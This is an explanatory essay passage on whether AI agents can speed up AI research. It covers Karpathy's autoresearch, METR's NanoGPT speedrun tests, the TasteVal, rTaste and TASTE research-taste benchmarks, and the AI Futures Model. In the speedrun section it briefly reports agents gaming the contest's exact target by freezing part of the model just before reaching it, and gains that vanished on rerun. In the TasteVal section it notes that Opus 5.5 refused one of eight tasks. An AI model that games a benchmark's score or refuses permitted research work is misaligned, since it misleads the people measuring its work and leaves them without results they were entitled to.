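Even ten trials are too many for a model that takes months to train. Researchers therefore tune small models, but the best learning rate normally changes as a model gets wider, and they used to rely on experience to adjust it. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) replaced much of this guesswork with a theoretical method called muP (maximal update parametrisation). It uses the mathematics of very wide networks to determine how each layer's starting values and learning rate should change with width, so that the best learning rate for a narrow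 model stays close to the best one for a wide model. If a small run takes a ten-thousandth of the compute of the full run, 37 trials use less than 0.4% of the full run's compute. But the method covers only certain settings, and it cannot be used to predict whether sparse attention will work in the large model.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, uses formulas in a similar way in nanochat, his small open-source program for training language models. The user chooses the number of layers and the program calculates the other hyperparameters. At first it had no formula for the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each adjustment. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy had tuned the batch size on a 12-layer model, where about half a million tokens worked well, but experiments showed that a 26-layer model did better with a million. He then wrote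 a rule that calculates the batch size from the number of layers, so nanochat's users no longer have to make that judgement.

### Autoresearch

Karpathy also ran the best-known test of what many short experiments can achieve. He had tuned nanochat by hand, drawing on two decades of experience, and thought the result was fairly good. In early 2026, in a setup he called "autoresearch", he gave the training code to an AI agent and told it to change the code repeatedly, train a small model for about five minutes each time, and keep the changes that improved the score.

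In the No Priors interview *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, Karpathy said he had not expected the agent to work, but overnight it found things he had missed. He had forgotten to apply weight decay to one group of parameters and had not tuned the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) carefully enough. An agent can retune settings that interact, which is tedious for a person.

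*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. A person trying one change a day would have needed nearly two years to run that many. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and when Karpathy applied its changes to a 24-layer model, the time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The improvements were therefore not specific to the 12-layer model, although both models are tiny by a leading lab's standards.

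One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site, thought that autoresearch mostly reinvented hyperparameter tuning. Karpathy replied that his agent could rewrite the code freely, but conceded that without more specific instructions it tended to do something similar to tuning. Another commenter objected that Bayesian optimisation, an older automatic method that uses the results so far to choose the next settings, would have found most of the changes much faster. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another project that speeds up the training of small models. The time fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, and some of the gain came from changes to the model's architecture, which a search through a fixed list of settings could not have found. But Karpathy chose where the agent should look, and other people had already done research there.

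One good choice of data had done more than the agent's 20 changes combined. Switching to the ClimbMix dataset cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, according to the leaderboard in Karpathy (2025), *nanochat*. A user had suggested it after Karpathy had tried at least three other datasets without success. The user may have had good judgement, or ClimbMix may have been the next trial in a search that was bound to succeed eventually.

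More chips make such a search faster, but not proportionally so. Another Hacker News commenter calculated that an autoresearch agent with 16 chips reached the same result in an eighth of the time it had taken with one. This eightfold speedup from 16 times as many chips corresponds to a parallelisation exponent of 0.75. It is only one comparison, but direct measurements of the penalty for searching in parallel are rare.

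Karpathy said the method suits only problems with an objective score that is easy to compute, such as making code faster without changing what it does. He also said agents still do senseless things, and compared working with one to talking to a brilliant PhD student and a ten-year-old at once. Even so, he told No Priors that researchers at the big labs should stop running experiments themselves and just add ideas to a queue for agents to test. He thought many researchers were too confident in their own judgement.

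### Apples within reach

If one agent can find 20 improvements in two days, ten agents would probably find fewer than 200. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing an algorithm to an apple tree and each possible improvement to an apple. People can reach every apple, while an agent is like a robot that picks faster but reaches only the low ones. A second robot of the same height mostly picks apples that the first would have picked anyway.

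Let *q* be the share of improvements that agents can reach. Let *x*_A and *x*_H be the amounts spent on agents and on people, and *r*_A and *r*_H the rates at which each finds improvements. The share of improvements still undiscovered is

*q* · e^(−*r*_A·*x*_A − *r*_H·*x*_H) + (1 − *q*) · e^(−*r*_H·*x*_H)

The first term covers improvements that both agents and people can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it cannot reduce the undiscovered share below 1 − *q*.

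Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements. Suppose also that, for each $1,000 spent, agents find 63% of the remaining improvements within their reach, while people find about 10% of all remaining improvements.

| Total spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

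The first $1,000 spent on agents finds 25% of all improvements, the second another 9%, and the third only 3%. Each gain is about 2.7 times smaller than the one before, so the return on further spending on agents falls exponentially. People find improvements slowly at first but overtake the agents at about $5,000.

The best plan is to begin with agents and switch to people once a dollar spent on either buys the same progress. In this example, that happens after about $1,800. A lab with $10,000 would then find 71% of the improvements, compared with 63% for people alone. People alone would need about $12,300 to find as many, so using agents saves the lab about $2,300. A lab with a million dollars would save the same amount, because agents can find the easy improvements only once. To gain more from automation, the lab needs agents that can find harder ones.

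In the model, judgement and volume have different effects. Running more agents increases *x*_A, but only a better agent increases *q*. If *q* rose from 40% to 60%, agents could find 50% more improvements than any number of the old agents could. If agents could reach every improvement, volume would fully replace judgement.

In practice, the line between reachable and unreachable improvements is not so sharp. Cunningham and Shetty assume that people search at random, although people can look where they expect to find something. They also assume that a discovery does not bring new improvements within an agent's reach, though it sometimes does. They leave out any shortage of chips. They roughly estimated that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-optimised algorithm as much as a professional could in a week to a month, though a second run would not add the same amount again.

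### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR, where Cunningham and Shetty work, tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants compete to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100s. A run now takes less than two minutes, so each trial uses little compute, and the winning entries are a public record of human progress.

In July 2026, METR reported giving six AI models the record-holding code from March, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. METR wanted to find each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human contributors make equal progress. In the apple example, the horizon is about $5,000.

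The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR ran their code again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Human entrants typically gain about that much with one or two contributions. METR's harness may have made the agents look expensive, since experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubted that the agents would have made much larger gains with cheaper experiments.

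The horizons are uncertain because they depend on how much it costs people to make progress. METR assumed that each 1% improvement costs people $2,500. If the cost is $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if the cost is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's assumption does not affect the size of the agents' improvements.

The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas worth adopting, but those ideas accounted for only 50–60% of the speed-up. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 versions of the code, most of them combinations of a few settings. After measuring which steps were slow, it also reorganised how the program loads data, which was one of its better ideas. But both agents also found tricks tailored to the speedrun's exact target, such as no longer updating part of the model just before it reached that target. The maintainer called most of the agents'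 changes "fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models.

People also run many trials. One of the two leading contributors METR interviewed tested about 30 ideas in roughly three days over Christmas. Most failed, but one, a new kind of attention, made training 3.1% faster. Each interviewee had spent only about $3,000–4,000 on computing for all their records combined, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That counts in favour of judgement, because trials in this contest are cheap. Ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speed-up, although they may have spent more time on it.

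Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger search, which the company ran on its idle chips. Two agents did about 10,000 runs in a version of the contest that counts training steps and mostly limits changes to the optimiser and various settings. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. Prime Intellect later acknowledged that the agents struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they focused too much on what people had already submitted.

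In a second test, Prime Intellect tried 18 models on eight chips per run. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps and Claude Sonnet 5 to 3,105. The runs differed in length, which may explain part of the gap. Still, Fable 5 beat the earlier result by far more than that result had beaten the human baseline, which is roughly what we would expect if better models can find improvements that weaker ones can't.

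### A few large gains or many small ones?

Running many experiments is most useful if progress consists of many small improvements that an agent can find one at a time. METR (April 2026) sorted the speedrun's first 77 records by how hard each idea was to see. A "shallow" change might adjust a hyperparameter or use someone else's software library, while a "moderate" one takes expertise to adapt. A "deep" change is new or borrows from a distant field in an unexpected way, and a "breakthrough" is new research that others widely adopt.

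Together, the records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. Shallow and moderate changes account for a factor of about 21. Speed-ups multiply, so the deeper ideas supplied the remaining factor of about 1.5. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found that almost all the speedrun's gains came from needing fewer calculations, rather than doing the same calculations faster, so the gains are algorithmic progress in the strict sense.

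However, these figures overstate the value of running many experiments, because many of the shallow changes imported ideas that other people had worked hard on. Record 12, for example, made training 30% faster through an easy switch to FlexAttention, an attention library that was hard to build. Ideas taken straight from elsewhere produced a 6.7-fold gain, compared with 1.6-fold for ideas that entrants invented themselves. As the supply of ready-made ideas shrank, entrants had to invent more. Only one of the first 20 records rests on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. METR roughly estimates that an invented change takes eight times as much work as an imported one for the same gain.

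*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, gives a very different picture of the field as a whole. As METR summarises it, the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as compute increases, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against its training data.

Tests on one small model can hardly detect gains that grow with scale. Suppose twenty tweaks each cut the compute needed by 1% at every scale. Together they make training 1.2 times as efficient. Suppose also that a new design is no better than the old one in a small test, but its efficiency relative to the old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. With a million times more compute, it is 64 times as efficient. An agent that keeps whatever scores best in the small test would keep all twenty tweaks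 and might well discard the new design.

Small experiments sometimes lead to important ideas. In 2024, Keller Jordan and others developed an optimiser called Muon in the NanoGPT speedrun. It cut the training time by 21%, and the developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 later adopted it. The short runs made Muon quick to test, but its inventors first had to come up with some original mathematics.

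So the history supports both sides, depending on the scale. Many small gains, most of them easy to test, drove progress on a fixed small model. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, progress at the frontier came from a few large ideas whose full value showed only when somebody tried them with a lot of compute.

### Where volume wins

Running many experiments can replace judgement where runs take little time and compute, scores are reliable and the changes that score well still help at full scale. Kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, meet all three conditions. An agent can time a new kernel in moments, check that its output is unchanged and test it on the chips the lab will use. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests code, made an important kernel for training Gemini 23% faster, according to Cunningham and Shetty. This is frontier work,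 but if the kernel took up 5% of the training time, the whole run would speed up by only about 1%.

Unreliable scores are a bigger problem when there are many trials, because more trials produce more flukes. Suppose an agent tests 700 changes that do nothing, and identical runs typically differ by about 0.5% (one standard deviation). The best of the 700 will look like an improvement of about 1.6%. Averaging eight runs of each promising change cuts the noise by a factor of 2.8 but uses more compute. When Karpathy trained the same model seven times, four runs beat GPT-2's score and three didn't. He could use a smoother measure instead, but there may not be one for many of the abilities labs care about, such as doing good research.

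Nobody has measured how much of a leading lab's work meets the conditions. METR expects that some of it does, including making finished models cheaper to run, prompting them better, and making post-training (the training that follows a model's main training run) more efficient. New methods for the main run mostly don't meet the conditions, because a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to find out whether one works, and small tests are only a partial substitute. Cunningham and Shetty likewise think that agents can't make most of the remaining improvements to the main run, but they describe their sketch of this as very heuristic.

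Karpathy expects labs to combine the two approaches, with swarms of agents tuning small models and passing the most promising ideas up to larger ones. He calls this "just engineering". But the number of trials a lab can run falls very quickly as the models get larger. If a lab sets aside as much compute for tests as for its main run, it can do 10,000 runs at a hundredth of the model's size, 100 at a tenth, or one at full size. At the smallest size, the lab can choose between ideas mostly by trying them and comparing the results. It can't try the alternatives when deciding what goes into the single full-sized run, so somebody has to judge which of the small results will hold at that size.

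## Do AI models have research taste?

A lab that can afford only one full-sized training run has to judge which changes to include, and an AI model might be able to make that judgement. Researchers tested the judgement of AI models several times in 2025 and 2026, and the results seem to conflict. The best models beat leading human experts at directing experiments on an assigned problem. But similar models did not clearly beat a very simple rule when ranking their own ideas, and most models did no better than chance at predicting which research proposals experts would prefer.

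### How TasteVal separates judgement from coding

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, comes closest to measuring judgement directly. Its eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions can't end up in a model's training data, but they published a similar task that they did not use.

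In that task, the researcher, who may be a person or an AI model, picks 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection. The score is how well that model predicts new text, averaged over the languages. The pool contains about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, but both count equally. If each language got an equal share, the small model would see the same Zulu text four or five times. The researcher has to decide whether that much repetition helps, and how strictly to filter out spam in a language with so little text.

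The researcher describes each experiment in words and writes no code itself. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiment on one H100 and reports the numbers without interpreting them. If the description leaves out something important, the coding agent sends it back instead of filling the gap. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The researcher can see how well each solution does on one set of data, but the final result depends on a second, hidden set.

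Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about their field beforehand and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. For each task, TasteVal compares a model's average result over six attempts with the best attempt from about three experts, so the baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert would be.

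Separating the researcher from the coder doesn't seem to have held Opus 4.8 back, even though the researcher never sees the code. Its compute multiplier was 0.84 when it only directed the experiments and 0.80 when it also wrote the code, a difference well within the margin of error.

### The best model against the experts

A compute multiplier of 2 means that a model needs half as much compute as the expert baseline to reach the same score. The final score in the table is 0 for a deliberately naive solution and 1 for the expert baseline, and it doesn't account for how long the model took.

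| Model | Compute multiplier (95% confidence interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| o3 | 0.08 (0.04–0.16) | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

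Claude Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole confidence interval lies above 1, so we can be fairly sure that it beat the baseline on tasks like these. We are much less sure by how much, because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude from one task to another, which makes the average depend heavily on which eight tasks Jaffe and Sherburn built. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the eight, but comparing all the models on the other seven hardly changes its multiplier, which becomes 2.25.

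An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary. A lab could therefore buy about 32 attempts by the model for the price of one by an expert. But those attempts would also use 32 times as much computing time, so the saving matters less to a lab short of chips than to one short of people.

### Why the two trends differ

Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Before that, it doubled every 14 months. The final score has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, without a similar acceleration.

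Both trends can describe the same improvement, because a researcher usually makes quick gains early in an attempt and slow ones later. Suppose the score rises with the fifth root of the compute spent, an assumption chosen to roughly match the figures. A 14% higher score then takes about 1.9 (1.14⁵) times as much compute, so a model that finished 14% ahead of the expert would have passed the expert's final score about halfway through its attempt. Doubling the score would take five doublings of compute, so if the final score doubles every 14.6 months, the compute multiplier will double about every 2.9 months.

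The same reasoning may explain part of the sudden acceleration. Between o1 and o3, the final score nearly doubled, but the compute multiplier rose only from 0.07 to 0.08. Both models finished with scores that the experts passed in the first few hours, when a large gain takes little time. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose by 13%, but the multiplier nearly tripled. By then the models' scores were in the range that the experts reached late in their attempts, when a small gain takes many hours. The multiplier's growth could therefore have accelerated even if the models had improved steadily.

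A lab should use the multiplier to estimate how many chips a model's judgement can replace, and the final score to estimate how much better its results will be. Extrapolating the fast trend makes some forecasts of AI progress come out much earlier, but it is riskier because the trend covers only about nine months and three doublings.

### More thinking, less computing

Models also choose better experiments when they think for longer. Claude Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 when it reasoned briefly, 0.97 at a medium setting and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep working while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This raised the total cost by 53% and made it about 1.38 times as efficient as at its highest normal setting, though the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement.

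The model's behaviour changed in ways that would make a gain plausible. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searched much more of the literature.

If the gain is real, it slightly weakens the case that experiment compute limits everything, because a lab with no spare chips for experiments could get more out of the runs it has by putting more thought into them. But AI models would need chips for this too, so a lab would have to check that those chips would not be more useful running experiments.

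### What TasteVal leaves out

TasteVal does not test how well models choose problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn picked problems whose scores are quick to compute and contain little noise. A research team at a lab often has to work out how to measure progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the validation data in four of the tasks to see how much the clean scores had helped. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, drops of this size could be due to chance. The experts had worked with visible scores, so we also don't know how much hiding them would have slowed a person. Both models nearly always built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of the training data, which was often a poor guide.

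The low noise may hide another weakness. Unlike the strongest experts, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance. This does little harm when noise is low, but in a lab where two identical runs can differ by as much as a typical improvement, it would add many useless changes to the model being developed.

The models did not invent anything either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 final submissions from 18 models by novelty. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines known parts in a new way, a "modified" one changes one of the parts, and an "invented" one contains a part that does not exist in the literature. None of the 540 qualified as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts.

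The experts who set the baseline did not invent anything either, perhaps because 40 hours on one chip leaves too little room for it. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. TasteVal therefore does not show whether models would fall behind people on a problem that needs a new idea.

It also can't show whether a model could direct a large cluster. A researcher with one chip can learn from every result before planning the next experiment, but one with a thousand chips has to plan many at once. Some of those decisions depend on guessing which results from small models will hold in a much larger one.

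### Ranking one's own ideas

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tests how well models choose between their own ideas. Kanke gave seven recent papers in natural language processing to six models, including Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments that might show whether a new direction was worth pursuing. It then estimated the chance that each experiment would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked the five. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a small team of agents.

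A separate AI agent then attempted all 415 proposed experiments, including those ranked last. This is the main strength of the design, because a lab normally doesn't learn what its rejected ideas would have produced. Three AI models judged the results without knowing the rankings. They rated most of the experiments sound, and 194 of the 415 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

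The experiment a model ranked first was the most valued of its five in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the model wrote down first worked about as well. The top-ranked experiments did better by 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15, so ranking may have added nothing. The two choices were the same experiment in 47% of cases.

The models tended to write obvious ideas first. Kanke asked each model to list obvious follow-ups to each paper, and 61% of the experiments written first were on one of these lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth. Experiments written first were also more likely than those written last to pass the models' own thresholds. A safe experiment often gives a clear answer, which may be why the AI judges valued it. But it is less likely to be the rare experiment worth a hundred ordinary ones, and on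 the judgement view, the purpose of taste is to find those rare experiments.

Different models also had the same ideas. For one paper, about a faster way to generate text, each of the four larger models wrote down the same check of the paper's argument first, whether it worked alone or as a team. This supports the worry that a lab with many AI researchers would get much less than a proportional gain, and suggests that mixing models from different companies may not help much.

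We can't conclude from *rTaste* that models choose worse than people, because no people took part. All three judges were AI models, and two of them were among the models Kanke was testing. The judges saw how each experiment had turned out before they rated its value. The models being tested were told that all five experiments would run regardless of the ranking, so they had less reason to think hard about it than a researcher with a limited budget.

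### Predicting which idea will work

Ranking research ideas well depends partly on predicting how they will turn out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two ideas from published papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time did no better than chance. After training on 6,000 older pairs, a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 77% of 1,585 new pairs right.

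Experts found the task hard too. On 45 pairs in their own fields, a majority vote among five researchers was right 22 times (48.9%), and the trained system was right 29 times (64.4%). Random guessing would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time, so the system probably had some skill, but 45 pairs are too few to say how much. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each prediction, much less than they would before committing a month to an idea.

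The jump from chance to 77% suggests that models can learn to predict which ideas will work if developers train them on examples. *rTaste*'s results may therefore reflect what developers have trained models to do more than what models could do. A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that models trained for this purpose matched or beat leading models while using less compute. It did not measure whether such a model would help researchers choose better experiments. Published papers are also a biased sample, because most ideas that fail completely are never published.

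Predictions become easier once there are results to learn from. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict an experiment's score from its description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. They measured the error as a fraction of the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Always predicting that the score will stay the same gives an error of 0.61, and random variation between runs keeps the error from falling below about 0.21. The best models have closed about half of this gap, with an error of around 0.4. If progress continues at the same rate, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

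In *rTaste*, the models had to predict without any earlier results, but their forecasts were still somewhat better than assuming that every experiment had the average chance of passing its threshold. A model that had studied the paper's code and searched the literature did not forecast measurably better than a fresh copy that had read only the paper and the five proposals. Averaging the forecasts of six models, which would be easy for a lab to do, worked slightly better than asking the model that had designed the experiments.

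### Agreeing with experts

When nobody can run the experiments, one way to test models' research taste is to check whether they prefer the same ideas as experienced researchers. Anthropic's *TASTE*, published in August 2026, does this with proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which the same researcher was confident in both ratings and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

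Other researchers' ratings agreed with these preferences 77% of the time, which is the estimate of expert performance. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 may have done slightly better than chance.

Some of the mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Better instructions or training might fix such faults without giving models any deeper judgement. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned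 for longer.

The expert figure of 77% applies only to pairs that passed filters designed to find clear preferences. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time. When they disagreed, it was often because they expected different experimental results or valued different things. Careful reading and discussion can remove some disagreements, but only an experiment can show whose expectations were right.

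Experts can also agree and be wrong. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) asked 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then rated the finished projects.

| Average overall rating out of 10 | Before execution | After execution |
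|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, but their scores then fell by about two points, compared with about 0.6 for the human ideas. The difference between these drops is statistically significant. The human ideas finished ahead, but their lead is not significant when each idea counts once. The model is also old, so the results provide little evidence about whether today's models have better ideas than people.

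The more lasting lesson is that reviewers' ratings of an idea before and after execution were only weakly related. The AI ideas that had most excited reviewers on paper tended to excite them less afterwards. So a model that matched expert preferences perfectly in *TASTE* might still choose poor experiments, and one that disagreed with the experts might sometimes be right.

Citations are another substitute for running the experiments. In late 2025, a small group asked leading models to rank 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they had gathered citations, and found that the models could hardly do it. Citations show how much other researchers used a paper, which depends on timing and fame as well as the quality of the idea. Nobody tested whether people could have done better.

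### Claude's next steps and its users'

Labs can also compare models' decisions with those of their own researchers. For *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic found 129 moments in real working sessions with Claude when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

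Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, five months later, won 64%. Anthropic notes that these results don't compare people and models fairly, because it picked moments when the researcher could have done better. When it checked 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

If a model wins 64% of comparisons when the researcher goes astray and 20% otherwise, it will win more than half overall, and so be the better guide, only if the researcher goes astray at least 68% of the time. Few researchers are likely to be that unreliable. But the calculation is rough, because many real decisions fall between the two groups and the 20% figure covers several models.

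A judge from the same family of models may also favour Claude's way of thinking, and nobody tested whether the suggested steps would have worked. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, since every model faced the same moments. It suggests newer models are better at noticing when an investigation is going wrong. A lab could use that skill by having a model question its researchers' plans, even if the researchers made most decisions.

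### Learning from results and choosing in advance

Models did well in TasteVal and poorly in *rTaste*, probably because TasteVal gave them many chances to learn from results. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in each attempt, and after each one it could drop a bad idea or build on a good one. In *rTaste*, a model had to rank its ideas before seeing any results. The difference can't be due to different generations of models, because both tested Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

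Suppose a researcher has five ideas, only one of which is good, and can't tell in advance which one it is. With 24 experiments, the researcher can test each idea once and have 19 experiments left to develop the best one, so at most about a fifth of the budget is wasted. With only enough compute for one experiment, the researcher will pick a bad idea 80% of the time.

Models therefore seem to have the taste to design the next experiment based on the last one, at least when the scores are clear. There is much weaker evidence that they can choose well before there are any results. Anthropic describes another case that fits this pattern. Its agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem with a clear score. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of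 combined working time and $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

None of this shows that people are good at choosing ideas in advance. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance, and reviewers' opinions of untried ideas were a poor guide to the finished projects. The people in those studies spent minutes or hours on each idea, and most were academic researchers, so we may learn little from them about somebody who has spent years training large models. Even so, a model's weak performance at this task is not enough to show that a person would do better.

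If judgement limits progress, how well models do at each of these skills matters more than their average performance. A lab that is short of people to direct small, well-defined experiments can now get much of that judgement from a model. But if its progress depends mainly on choosing problems, or on deciding which ideas deserve a very large run, there is little evidence from tests so far that it should hand those choices to a model. Labs do not yet seem to rely on agents to set their research agendas.

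Kanke suggests testing this more directly by giving a model a fixed research budget and letting it divide the money among its own ideas, changing the split as results come in. Human researchers with the same budget would provide the missing comparison. To settle the question for a large lab, the test would also have to include some ideas that need big runs, and fund the ideas that both the people and the models had rejected.

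## What each view predicts about automating research

Suppose a lab gets AI systems that write and debug code far faster than its staff do, but choose experiments no better than its median researcher. On the headcount view, algorithmic progress speeds up a great deal immediately, and better judgement adds little later. On the judgement view, progress speeds up somewhat at first, then much more once AI systems learn to choose experiments well. On the compute view, faster coding helps little, and better judgement helps only as far as it saves runs, for example by dropping experiments whose results the lab could have predicted.

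Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) comes closest to the headcount prediction. It argues that soon after AI can do every part of AI research, a lab could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers, which would make progress much faster. Progress would then keep accelerating if the efficiency of AI software grows faster than the research effort behind it. Efficiency has doubled roughly every six months, and Forethought finds that this is probably faster than the growth in research effort, measured by the number of human researchers. If so, each gain in efficiency would let a lab run enough extra AI researchers to make the next gain faster. But these AI researchers would choose experiments as well as code them, so the forecast does not show what coders alone would achieve.

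### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model can represent all three views, depending on the values of a few of its 33 parameters. It models a lab with a chain of equations, starting with coding.

As AI systems become more capable, the share of coding tasks they can do rises along an S-shaped curve. Human coders move to the tasks that remain. The model assumes that one coding task is a poor substitute for another, so the remaining tasks hold back the rest. Its default setting implies that if AI does a share *f* of the tasks in practically no time, the lab's coding labour rises by a factor of

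L = 1 / (1 − f)^1.5

If AI does 90% of the tasks, for instance, the lab has about 32 times as much coding labour as before. Under Amdahl's law, which allows no substitution, it would have ten times as much.

Next, the model combines coding labour with experiment compute, *C*, to get experiment throughput, *X*. It uses a version of the CES formula from the case for compute:

X = [α(C^ζ)^ρ + (1 − α)(L^λ)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

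The exponent λ is the parallelisation penalty for coders, and is about 0.5 in the model. The exponent ζ, about 0.65, is a similar penalty for using many chips at once. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, which means labour and compute are slight complements.

Research effort, which is research taste, *T*, times throughput, then raises software efficiency, *S*, at the rate

Ṡ/S = T × X / S^β

This equation has the same form as Jones's equation for the production of ideas, and the exponent β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The model multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get "effective compute", its measure of how capable the lab's AI is. As effective compute grows, the AI can do more of the coding and its taste improves, which completes the loop.

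The table shows how much coding automation alone would raise throughput if the lab bought no chips. The figures use equal weights for labour and compute (α = 0.5) and set λ to 0.5. These settings are illustrative, not the modellers' forecast.

| Share of coding AI does | Coding labour | Throughput with plentiful chips | Throughput if ρ = −0.155 | Throughput if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
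| 90% | 32 times | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 2.0 times |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 99.9% | 32,000 times | 178 times | 8.0 times | 4.2 times |
| All of it, instantly | No limit | No limit | 88 times | 5.7 times |

The column for plentiful chips corresponds to the headcount view and the last column to the compute view. The two views predict nearly the same speed-up when AI does half the coding, but when it does 99%, the headcount view predicts a speed-up ten times as large.

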